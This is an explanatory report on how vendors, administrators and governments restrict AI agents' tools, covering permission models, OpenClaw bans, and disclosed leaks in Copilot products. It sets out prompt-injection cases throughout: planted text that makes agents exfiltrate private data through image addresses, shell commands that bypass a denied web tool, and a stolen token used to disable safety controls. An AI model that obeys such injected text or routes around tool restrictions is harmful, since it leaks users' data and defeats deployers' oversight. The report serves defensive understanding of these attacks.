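# Switching Off AI Agent Capabilities: Who Decides, and on What Evidence

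## What does it mean to switch off a capability of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often in many steps and without a person approving each one. A tool is a function that the model can call and other software runs, such as fetching a web page, running code or sending a message. Tools let a language model, which can otherwise only write text, delete a file or email a stranger, so choosing an agent's tools is one of the main ways people control what it does.

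Agent products therefore have capability toggles, settings that allow, limit or forbid a tool or a kind of action. The companies that train the models set some of these, and vendors of agent software, workplace administrators and individual users set others. Governments can sometimes demand a restriction. All of them act on the same mechanism, which a single tool call can illustrate.

### One tool call, step by step

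Suppose a user asks an assistant for the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The model can only request the lookup, by writing a short structured message that names the weather tool and gives "Paris" as the location. Software outside the model reads the message, checks it against a policy if the developer has written one, then runs the lookup and sends back the result. The model then answers the user or requests another tool.

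OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer guide that the weather example comes from, divides the exchange into five steps. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for Claude models and states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

Neither guide includes the policy check in its outline of the loop, so somebody has to add it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a system built around this check, in which the model proposes an action and the program hosting the agent authorises or refuses it and keeps a record. The paper offers no formal proof of safety, and it does not claim that prompting or training alone can govern an agent.

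How closely a developer can control a tool also depends on whose computer runs it. Most tools run on the developer's side, where the developer can inspect every request before acting on it. Anthropic runs a few, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and several searches may take place before the developer's application receives any response. The developer can still leave such a tool out of the list, but has less opportunity to judge each call.

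### Prompt injection

Problems usually arise when a tool's result goes back to the model. The text of a fetched web page, for example, joins the user's request in a single stream. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The attacker need not be the user and only has to control something the agent will read, such as an email or a shared document, and the text may be invisible to a human reader (Microsoft, 2025). A successful injection can lead to actions the user never asked for, or to data exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it.

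Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this fix does not carry over, because a language model has no built-in distinction between the two. The agency prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with real authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) quotes the agency's technical director as saying that a complete fix may never come. If that is right, people who run agents have to limit what a successful injection can do, and switching off capabilities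 is one way to do that.

### Where to cut

The earliest way to switch off a tool is to leave it off the list that the application gives the model, so the model has no indication that the tool exists. The application can also list the tool but refuse calls to it later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both options. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that denies a tool by name removes it from the list, while a rule that denies only certain uses leaves the tool listed and blocks matching calls. Deny rules take precedence over rules that require asking the user, which take precedence over allow rules, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban.

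Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tested the two restrictions together on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. By default, OpenClaw offered 15 tools in every session, though a summarising task used only one. Their add-on shows the agent only the tools that suit the type of task, and a separate component checks each call before it runs. Of 100 hostile tasks, the software blocked 38, the model refused 54, and eight went through. The researchers class those eight as benign attempts. The checker also wrongly blocked about 22 legitimate file-writing operations.

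Refusing an agent one tool may not remove a capability, because another tool may provide it. Anthropic warns that an agent without its web-fetching tool can still reach the internet with ordinary command-line programs if it can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's rules on shell commands have a similar weakness, because they match the text of a command and can miss the same program started in a different form. For a restriction that must hold, the company points to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program or agent can reach. The operating system then blocks the network connection, whichever program tries to open it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes such a sandbox for the coding agent Codex, with no network access by default.

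The remaining place to switch off a capability is the interface, the window in which the user reads the answer. The interface loads images and turns addresses into links after the model has finished writing. It does this without a tool call, so refusing tool calls can't prevent it.

### Fixed rules and trained refusals

AI companies also train their models to ignore injected instructions, and the training works much of the time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the observed attacks on ChatGPT that try to extract secrets fail because the model refuses. It also describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which succeeded in half of the tests.

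Microsoft describes training and similar measures as probabilistic defences, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence is a design choice that guarantees a particular attack will fail, whatever the model writes. Suppose a model refuses 99 attacks in 100. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better than this because they can reuse what worked. A correctly written rule that stops the application from contacting unknown servers keeps working however many times an attacker tries.

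OpenAI compares the agent to a support worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to recognise false stories but expects some to succeed, so the payment system caps the refund. In its analysis, OpenAI looks for a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous once the attacker has that influence. Removing either one stops the attack.

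But the guarantee covers only what the rule describes. Sidik and Rokach also tested their software on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, using 949 cases in which a tool's output contained hostile text. The attacks succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time without the software and 88.9 per cent with it. They point out that their software controls tool calls, whereas these attacks influence the model's reasoning through the text it reads. If the user's task needs the email tool, the tool stays on, and the agent can use it to email the attacker as well as a colleague. Removing unneeded tools reduced success on ordinary tasks by only one percentage point, but it does little to prevent misuse of the tools a task requires.

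### A worked example: the image that carries data away

A user asks an assistant to compare a private contract with the standard terms on a public website. The assistant reads the contract with its file tool and fetches the website with its browsing tool. Both calls are legitimate and necessary for the task. But somebody has planted hostile instructions in the web page, and the model follows them. Its answer includes an image whose address contains a few details from the contract.

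To show an image, the user's browser has to request it from the server named in the address. That server belongs to the attacker and receives the whole address, including the contract details. The user doesn't have to click anything and may not notice the leak. Willison (2024) writes in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that the leak requires private data, untrusted data and a chat window that displays images, and that GitHub fixed it by blocking images from untrusted domains.

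The switches in the table differ in how much of the task survives.

| Switch | Effect on the leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off file access | The contract never reaches the model, though other private data in the conversation still can | The assistant cannot make the comparison |
| Turn off browsing | The hostile page never reaches the model; an uploaded file could still carry an injection | The user has to supply the standard terms |
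| Browse saved copies of pages only | None on its own: the image request comes from the user's browser | Pages may be missing or out of date |
| Block all outside images | The request never leaves | No photographs or charts from the web |
| Load images from an allowlist of sites | Stops direct requests to the attacker's server | Images from unlisted sites disappear |
| Ask before loading an image | Depends on the user's answer | Interruptions |

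Saved pages don't help here because they only stop the browsing tool from contacting an attacker's server, and the saved copy may still contain the hostile text. This is one reason to combine switches. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits both live browsing and images, though OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results under it may be "limited, unavailable, or stale". A sandbox around the agent's code would not help with the image either, since the request starts on the user's side.

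Blocking images at the interface is the easiest way to break this chain completely, provided that the user can do without them. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft fixed the problem in its Bing Chat assistant in May 2023 with a browser instruction that generally prevented images from loading.

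An allowlist lets an agent load images only from named sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why the company chose a different method. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a check on the first address can miss the final destination. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. OpenAI instead compares the exact address with an index of public pages, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's private information, so the agent may load it automatically. For any other address, the agent looks for a different source or warns the user. The check protects only against leaks through the address, and OpenAI does not present it as evidence that a page's content is trustworthy.

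### Disabling, narrowing, requiring approval, withdrawing

People use "switching off" for four different acts. Two of them are disabling a tool, which removes it altogether, and narrowing it, which keeps the tool but reduces what it can reach. OpenAI's *Web search* describes both options for web search in the company's agent service. The developer can choose live search, search of saved content only, or no search, and can restrict results to as many as 100 named domains. If the developer leaves search out, a user cannot turn it on by asking for it in the conversation. Codex searches saved content by default, which reduces exposure to hostile pages, but OpenAI tells users to still treat the results as untrusted.

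Requiring approval leaves the capability in place, but a person must approve its use. Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. The strength of this control depends on how carefully the person reads, and on whether a person is involved at all. Codex can pass eligible approval requests to a second AI agent, which replaces a human decision with a probabilistic defence. Organisations often mix these controls. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy for its own staff's use of Codex that permits expected destinations, blocks certain others, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and limits web search to saved pages.

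Withdrawing a model is a much larger step. The vendor stops offering it, or a deployer (the organisation or person that puts the agent to use) stops running it. This ends all of the model's tool calls, along with uses that never involved a tool, such as translation. Withdrawal makes sense when the fault lies in the model. It would do little about the image leak, because a replacement model with the same file access, browsing and image display would be open to the same attack.

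### Incidents and risk assessments

An incident-driven decision is a decision to restrict a capability because something went wrong or a researcher demonstrated a weakness. The demonstration may be only a proof of concept, which shows that an attack works but is not evidence that it harmed anyone. A risk-assessed decision is a decision to restrict a capability after weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the capability's usefulness, whether or not an incident has happened.

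Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give a procedure for the second kind of decision. They separate an agent's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions to use them. The assessor asks whether the task needs the affordance, then identifies the actions it would make possible and their bad consequences. The assessor then grants the fewest permissions that will do the job, weighing the benefits against the loss of human oversight. They are concerned with humans losing control of AI systems, including catastrophic cases, but the same questions apply to a browsing tool in an office. For example, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that internet access in Codex's cloud version is off by default because of the security risks, and that users can enable it for the sites they need.

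An outside report and a company's own judgement can both shape a decision to restrict a capability. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that technique, then looked for related ones and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. The company decided how far the restrictions went based on its own judgement of what else could leak data.

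## Who can turn an agent's tools on and off?

Several parties share the power to restrict an agent, and they know different things. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends it requests, and anyone who later retrains the model or builds software around it. Microsoft, for example, could act on Rehberger's report because it controlled the window in which Copilot displayed images, but it had no way to judge whether a particular law firm should let Copilot open client files.

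In most workplace products, the vendor decides which tools an agent can have and which are on by default. An administrator, the person who sets the agent's permissions for others in an organisation, then sets limits for the workplace, and the user chooses within them.

### From vendor to user

Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* describes four levels of control over a feature such as web search. Anthropic can fix the feature on or off in a customer's contract, and nobody at the customer can change that. Otherwise, an owner of the organisation's account turns it on or off for everyone. If it is on, custom roles determine which members get it. Members who have it can still turn it off. The strictest setting applies, so members cannot turn web search on if the organisation's settings deny it.

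The rules are finer for connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Slack or Google Drive. An administrator can give each tool on a connector one of three settings, which run from strict to permissive: Blocked, Needs approval and Always allow. If an employee has several roles, the most permissive one counts. Claude then compares that result with the organisation's own policy for the tool and applies the stricter of the two:

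ceiling = min(organisation's policy, max(grants from the employee's roles))

Suppose one of an employee's roles blocks the tool that posts Slack messages and another always allows it. The combined role setting is Always allow. If the organisation's policy is Needs approval, Claude still has to ask before posting each message. The employee can keep that requirement or block the tool, but the menu no longer offers the option to skip approval.

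Sometimes whoever runs the connected service, who is outside this chain, must also allow an action. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that some ChatGPT actions in Outlook and Teams need permission from an administrator of Microsoft Entra, the system in which an organisation manages its Microsoft accounts. That administrator may be a different person from the owner of the ChatGPT workspace. The action works only if the permission is granted in Entra and the action is separately turned on in ChatGPT, so either person can stop it.

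### ChatGPT: roles that add up, and one that does not

When two settings conflict, the software needs a rule for which one applies. ChatGPT's managed workspaces use one rule for ordinary roles and another for Lockdown Mode.

An ordinary custom role can set a permission to On, Off or Default, and Default uses the setting for the whole workspace. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* states that these roles add up, so a member keeps a permission if any one role grants it. For example, when web search is on for the workspace, an employee whose finance role turns it off can still use it if she also has a general staff role set to Default. To remove her web search through ordinary roles, an owner has to set it to Off in every role she has.

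In ChatGPT, the workspace setting is the default for ordinary roles, and a role set to On can grant a permission even when the workspace setting is off. In Claude, no role can grant a permission that the organisation has turned off.

A member with several custom roles in Claude gets every permission that any of those roles grants. Anthropic says it designed them this way so that a basic role can cover common features and other roles can add to it. This suits an organisation that mostly wants to hand out tools, but it makes taking a tool away from one person awkward. An administrator has to change every role that grants the tool, move the person out of the relevant groups, or turn the tool off for everyone. Anthropic offers a view that lists everything a member can do and the role that grants each item, which makes the relevant roles easier to find.

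*RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (December 2025), guidance on ChatGPT for educational institutions, stated without exception that if one role allows a capability and another denies it, the permission overrides the denial. Lockdown Mode roles are now an exception. ChatGPT evaluates them separately, and their restrictions hold even if an ordinary role grants the same capability. To restore access, a workspace owner has to remove the member or group from the Lockdown Mode role.

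Administrators of a managed workspace choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay on for a Lockdown Mode role. OpenAI ranks these choices by how easily an attacker could use them to send data out. It recommends against allowing any action in an untrusted app. It also recommends against write actions, which create or change something, unless the administrator is sure that no attacker could see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data out, but it can supply the data an attacker wants.

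A personal account has no administrator to make these choices, so Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and app actions that write, whenever they conflict with its protections. But the person who turned it on can suspend it for a single chat by clicking a label beside the message box, and it stays on in other chats. OpenAI describes the same control for small businesses that buy ChatGPT without a managed contract, so an employee there may be able to suspend Lockdown Mode when an employee of a large company cannot.

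For many apps, administrators can also allow reading but forbid writing. They can decide in advance whether to enable all new actions an app gains, only those that read, or none. Choosing none doesn't affect existing actions. A separate setting determines when ChatGPT must ask the user before acting.

Some of these controls are easy to misread because an empty list can either block access or remove a restriction. If an administrator leaves the list of permitted shared drives in Google Drive explicitly empty, ChatGPT can't open any shared drive. But clearing the lists of teams in Microsoft Teams removes the restriction they imposed. OpenAI sensibly tells administrators to test one permitted item and one forbidden item after each change.

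### OpenClaw: profiles, additions and denials

OpenClaw usually runs on a computer that the deployer controls. Entries in a configuration file turn its tools on and off. A hobbyist may be the deployer, administrator and user.

A profile sets the baseline. OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* lists four. The minimal profile offers little beyond a status report and maintenance. The coding profile includes tools for files, shell commands, the web and memory, and the messaging profile centres on conversations. The full profile removes the filter. Three kinds of list then modify the baseline:

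- `alsoAllow` adds tools to the profile.
- `allow` narrows the agent to an explicit list.
- `deny` removes tools and overrides everything else.

The first two names are easy to confuse. Swif's *OpenClaw tools access policy*, written for administrators who manage OpenClaw through Swif's software, explains the difference. OpenClaw's *Tool policy* adds that the program rejects a configuration that uses both in the same place.

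Suppose an owner starts from the coding profile, adds the tool that sends messages, and denies the group of web tools. The agent can edit files and send messages, but it has no tool for searching or fetching web pages. Putting web search on an `alsoAllow` list for one particular model would not bring it back, because the denial wins. (The agent could still reach the internet through a shell command, for the reasons given earlier.)

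OpenClaw has one tool that writes files and another that applies edits to them. Allowing the writing tool also allows the editing tool on compatible models, but denying it does not deny the editing tool. An owner who wants to prevent changes to files has to deny both tools by name or deny the whole file group.

Owners can set different rules for different senders, so a guest who messages the agent in a group chat gets fewer tools than the owner. OpenClaw advises owners to identify people by account number, since anyone can change their display name. The check covers only the person who sent the request, so it offers little protection when a trusted person asks the agent to read a hostile page.

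For organisations, OpenClaw lets the owner of the whole installation set a further limit on tools. This limit applies after all the ordinary permissions, including in conversations that the agent's owner starts. The installation's owner has to list each permitted tool by its exact name, because the program rejects wildcards and groups here. Any change requires a restart. The limit covers only what the model can call, so people who administer the system directly keep their own powers.

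An overlooked On setting in one of ChatGPT's ordinary roles leaves a tool available to someone who should not have it, whereas an overlooked entry in an OpenClaw deny list leaves a tool missing, which the user will probably notice and report. For a dangerous tool, the second mistake is much less harmful, which is a good argument for letting denials override permissions wherever a restriction matters.

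### What starts on

Many administrators will never change most of these settings, so the vendor's defaults matter a lot. The table compares the defaults that OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenClaw document.

| Product | Starting state | Who can change it | What an administrator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | A selected set of apps is on in new workspaces; apps added later are generally off | Owners create and assign roles; administrators manage apps | Records of supported app activity, on eligible accounts |
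| ChatGPT Business | Apps are on | Administrators, for the whole workspace | Each member's access to models |
| Claude Enterprise | Chat is on in every custom role, and long automated coding runs are on for the organisation; standing approval for connector tools that write is off in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks | Owners, for the whole organisation; role managers, for groups | Each member's combined permissions and the role behind each |
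| OpenClaw, new local installation | Coding profile, with file, shell and web tools | Whoever controls the configuration | Blocked calls, without the rule that blocked them |

The clearest difference between the two kinds of ChatGPT workspace is in Google Drive. ChatGPT's newer actions for Google documents, spreadsheets and slides are on by default in Business workspaces, but off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an administrator enables them. A likely reason is that large organisations have staff to review each app, while small firms want the product to work immediately. But a small firm's documents may be just as sensitive, and it is less likely to have someone to review the apps.

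OpenAI asks administrators to decide before launch which capabilities staff should have on the first day and which should come later or with limits. Anthropic lets an administrator give a role every capability at once. That role also gets new capabilities as Anthropic releases them, so the administrator accepts future tools without having seen them.

OpenClaw's defaults are more permissive. Its *Configuration — built-in tool settings* shows that web search and web fetching are on by default, while the check that detects an agent repeating the same tool call in a loop is off. Giving a new user shell commands and web access by default makes the program useful immediately, but it also gives the agent access to private files, untrusted text and a way to send data out before the user has decided whether to allow them.

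GitHub's command-line version of Copilot leaves more to the individual. According to GitHub's *Allowing tools*, the user can hide a tool from the model or refuse particular calls to it, with options that last for one session. Permanent approval of a web address covers the whole domain and every later session, although a deny rule overrides it. A user who gives permanent approval to get through one task can therefore change what the agent may do for months.

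People who can edit roles also hold a good deal of power. Anthropic warns that a member who manages identity and access can widen their own permissions, and tells organisations to give that job only to trusted security and IT staff. In ChatGPT, only workspace owners can create or assign custom roles. They can let a group's manager edit a role assigned to that group, but the edit affects every group that shares the role.

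A log of an agent's actions will show that it sent a file, but it may not show who gave it permission to send files. OpenClaw's permanent log records that the program blocked a call, but not which rule was responsible. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, the rule appears only in more detailed diagnostic messages. Claude shows an employee the same notice whether a role or the organisation's policy has blocked a tool, so the employee can't tell whose decision to question.

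### Blocking the whole product

An administrator who doubts that these settings will work can block the whole product. In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner told companies to do this with AI browsers, which have a built-in assistant that can read web pages and carry out tasks on them. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the firm's advice that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

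Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the risks behind Gartner's call to block AI browsers, including prompt injection, stolen passwords, mistaken purchases such as booking the wrong flight, and company data passing to outside AI services. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their security training. It argued that the default settings put user experience ahead of security, and that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to keep the block for longer.

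The magazine also cites two pieces of outside research. In October 2025 the security company SquareX described design weaknesses in browsers such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. A month later Cato Networks showed how an attacker could hide instructions in the address of a legitimate website. Neither is evidence of how often attackers had succeeded.

Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 accepted that the risks were poorly understood but objected to a blanket ban, which he said rarely lasts. He thought companies should assess the AI service behind each browser and adopt it gradually. Gartner's advice doesn't rule this out, since it recommended blocking the browsers until companies can manage the risks. They disagree about what companies should do until then. A ban is quick and requires little knowledge of each product, while many companies lack the expertise to do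 an assessment.

In February 2026, within weeks of OpenClaw's surge in popularity, three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, told employees not to use it at work. Kakao's ban covered its internal network and work devices. Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*, quotes Kakao as saying it wanted to protect the company's information assets. BizHankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao* attributes the bans to a judgement that existing security systems could not adequately control an agent with access to internal systems and data.

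Neither article mentions an incident at any of the three companies, and the warnings at the time were about the product in general. Asia Economy's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* cites a notice from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that a badly configured OpenClaw could lead to cyberattacks and data leaks. It also cites reports of exposed access keys and of prompt injection that extracted personal and financial information. The ministry recommended checking network exposure and strengthening access controls, but the Korean companies went further on much the same evidence.

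Chinese institutions followed in March. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes notices to government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks. Some barred employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company network. Others only required prior approval. Some also required staff who had already installed it to inform their superiors, so that someone could check the device and perhaps remove the software. The state was acting mainly as an employer. At the same time, several local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw.

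That report's reasons are again mostly about design: OpenClaw needs broad access to private data, communicates with the outside and reads untrusted content. The report also mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage, but it does not link this to the notices. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* notes that a national vulnerability database published security guidelines at about the same time, and that the central bank issued a warning on AI in finance.

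In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found that a malicious web page could steal the token that gave access to a user's OpenClaw installation. An attacker with the token could turn off OpenClaw's safety controls and run commands. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported the flaw on 4 February and said that no widespread exploitation had been confirmed. It told users to install the corrected version and replace their credentials, but did not tell them to stop using the program.

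A month later Krebs on Security (2026) reported that many users had left OpenClaw's administration page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by trying to break into them, warned that outsiders could read every credential the agent used from a misconfigured page. The owner also edits the agent's deny list on this page, so an attacker who can reach it can turn blocked tools back on.

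Advisers who saw the same weaknesses recommended different responses. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reports that a Gartner advisory called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default". Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) concludes that the program does not belong on an ordinary work computer and that for most environments the right decision may be not to deploy it. For organisations that want to evaluate it anyway, Microsoft recommends a separate machine, accounts created only for the agent, no sensitive data, and regular reinstallation. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published guidance on experimenting with OpenClaw safely and warned that users have to supply many of the protections themselves.

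These positions differ less than they appear to. A bank with thousands of employees cannot easily confirm that each one has set up an isolated machine, so a ban may be the only version of Microsoft's advice that it can enforce. A university has many independent users and less control over their computers, so an urgent instruction to update may protect more of them than a ban they would ignore. The published accounts include no estimate of how likely harm was or how much useful work the bans prevented. Without those estimates, the bans fall short of full risk assessments, even though no reported loss at the banning organisations prompted them.

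### What each side can know

The administrator knows what the agent could damage. OpenAI's advice on Lockdown Mode depends on this knowledge, since someone has to judge whether an attacker could see the result of a write action. Posting a comment in a document may be safe in a company where only colleagues can open it and unsafe in one that shares its documents with customers. OpenAI can't tell which case applies from the name of the action. It also can't tell which files are confidential, which employees handle them, or how much disruption the business can bear if it loses a tool.

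*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a system for managing cloud networks in which more than 20 AI agents use over 30 internal tools. The team that owns each tool writes its access policy, which moves these decisions closer to the people with local knowledge. A team can let an agent look up a device but not change the device's settings, or reject any request that names a production system. By default agents can only read, and they can never do more than the person they act for.

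A central group managed the policies for the first three months, and then the tool teams took over. The median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. The researchers also report that agents made no unauthorised changes in eight months and that the system wrongly blocked 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other improvements over the same period may explain part of the difference. Faster changes are also not necessarily better. But every change to a policy needs a reviewer's approval and stays in the version history, so anyone investigating later can see who made it, which many logs don't show.

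Malik and colleagues acknowledge that tool teams may lack the security expertise to write good policies, so they keep central rules that no team can override. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly set some limits that customers cannot change.

Those central limits make sense because a vendor sees things no single customer can. OpenAI can observe attacks across many ChatGPT accounts, while an administrator may see one or none. A vendor also knows which tools it is about to release and often learns of a flaw before its customers do. OpenClaw's developers released the fix for the stolen-token flaw shortly before the public disclosure on 3 February. In that interval, an administrator who read only public reports had no specific reason to restrict the program.

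What the vendor can do with such knowledge depends on where the agent runs. If the vendor runs it, one update can protect everyone. Microsoft points out that an organisation running the agent on its own machines takes on responsibility for the computer, the add-ons and the agent's stored data. OpenClaw's developers, for example, can publish a fix, but each deployer has to install it.

An organisation may be a deployer without knowing it. Microsoft recommends first finding out where OpenClaw is already running, and it supplies searches for the program's current and former names in the activity records of company computers. The organisation then has to establish which accounts each agent uses and which outside text can influence it. Individual users are poorly placed to do this work. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer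 says that people can give the agent more authority than they realise, and that most average users are unlikely to fully understand the security problems.

Administrators' control also has limits, particularly where an employee works outside the company's account. Anthropic's connector rules don't apply to connectors that a member runs on their own computer. OpenAI gives the example of an employee who tries to connect her personal ChatGPT account to an app with her work email address. Her employer's ordinary workspace settings don't apply to that account. An Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI to block new connections of this kind for a list of supported apps, but existing ones stay in place.

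Vendors similarly depend on deployers. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, checking and restricting AI models in use, and finds that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. That finding applies when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to moderate skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

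## What do vendors do when a researcher reports a leak?

Researchers who find a way to leak data from an AI product usually tell the vendor privately and publish after it has responded. The report gives the vendor a proof of concept, but in most published cases there are no known victims. The vendor can remove the feature, repair it or leave it alone. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have done all three with their Copilot products.

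### GitHub turns off images

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found that hidden text in a proposed code change could make GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant on GitHub's website, leak another user's private code through image requests. He reported the problem through HackerOne, which handles such reports for companies. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10. In his demonstrations, Mayraz extracted the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project and had Copilot search a user's code for cloud access keys. He did not report any theft by real attackers.

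At the time, GitHub already allowed Copilot Chat to load images only from GitHub's own domains. Images from elsewhere had to pass through a GitHub forwarding service that checked each address for a valid signature, and Mayraz's attack went through that service. According to Mayraz, GitHub responded by disabling image rendering in the chat completely, though it could have tried to repair the service or barred the chat from using it. GitHub told him that the fix was in place as of 14 August.

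SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports a narrower change, saying GitHub told Mayraz it had disallowed the use of the forwarding service to leak sensitive user information. Both descriptions can be true, since a chat that shows no images makes no image requests. But the evidence for a complete shutdown is Mayraz's account, not a public announcement by GitHub.

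Turning off images blocked the route that let private data leak without the user noticing. It could not, by itself, stop hidden text from influencing Copilot's answers or stop a user from clicking a link that contained private data, both of which Mayraz had demonstrated.

Copilot can still read images. GitHub announced in *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026) that users could attach them to a chat on its website. Attaching an image to a question is separate from displaying one in an answer, so this doesn't show that GitHub has reversed the shutdown.

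### The 2024 fix was in a different product

GitHub had also fixed a similar leak in 2024, but in a different product with the same name. That leak was in the Copilot Chat extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's program for writing code, which runs on the programmer's own computer. The 2024 fix seems milder, but because the products differ, the two decisions don't show GitHub becoming stricter about one product.

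The earlier fix may not have been milder either. Rehberger reported the leak on 25 February 2024 with a working demonstration. GitHub replied on 6 March that the bug was valid and that it was already tracking it, and confirmed a fix on 12 June, after he asked for an update. He had recommended that GitHub display no links or images or, if it had to, only those from an allowlist of domains. Afterwards he wrote that the extension no longer seemed to display images, which would mean GitHub had switched image display off entirely, but Willison wrote that the fix blocked only untrusted domains.

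Vulners' *GitHub*, a short summary of a report to GitHub's bounty programme, supports Willison. It describes a fix that allowed images only from trusted domains and added warnings about links. But the summary has no date and refers to Copilot's "client interfaces" in general, so it may concern another report. Rehberger knew the extension well but hedged his description. The available accounts don't settle whether Willison or Rehberger was right.

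### Repairs that kept the feature

Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search looks through a company's email, calendars and files. The security company Varonis showed that one click on a specially written Microsoft link could make the tool find private data and send it to an attacker. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) demonstrates the theft of an email's subject line, which can contain a login code.

Microsoft published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published the details. The company rated the flaw Critical, recorded no exploitation and said it had already "fully mitigated" the problem. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft gave no details of the repair, and neither company mentioned any loss of function.

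In SearchLeak, as in CamoLeak, the data left in an image request through a site that the product trusted. Varonis advised companies to review their lists of trusted sites for any that will fetch an address supplied by a user. Blocking all images might have closed this route too, but Microsoft did not say in its advisory whether it had done so.

Customers could do little themselves. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft* points out that watching for suspicious links and training staff would not have let them disable the threat. Since April, Microsoft had let administrators uninstall the assistant by policy, but that would also have removed all its other functions.

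Varonis does not say when it reported SearchLeak. Its *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another flaw, a one-click leak in the consumer version of Copilot, which Varonis disclosed to Microsoft in December 2025. Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, about eight months later. Varonis saw no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, and it does not mention any temporary restriction during those months. Switching off a feature can be a useful stopgap, since the vendor can restore it once the repair is ready.

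Microsoft took a different approach in Copilot Studio, its platform for companies to build their own agents. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Zenity copied a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built and Microsoft had publicised. Instructions in an email made the copy send customer records to the attacker without any human involvement. The copy held little data, and the researchers did not attack McKinsey's own agent.

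Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not explain what it had changed. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises malicious prompts. The original emails no longer worked, but Sharbat warned that an attacker could phrase the same request in many other ways and that "prompt injection is still possible".

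The filter is a probabilistic defence. Microsoft could have added a deterministic one by preventing such agents from sending email to unfamiliar addresses, but many customers build them to answer strangers. Sharbat advises deployers to restrict who can trigger an agent by email. That would work for an internal mailbox, but a public help desk has to accept messages from strangers.

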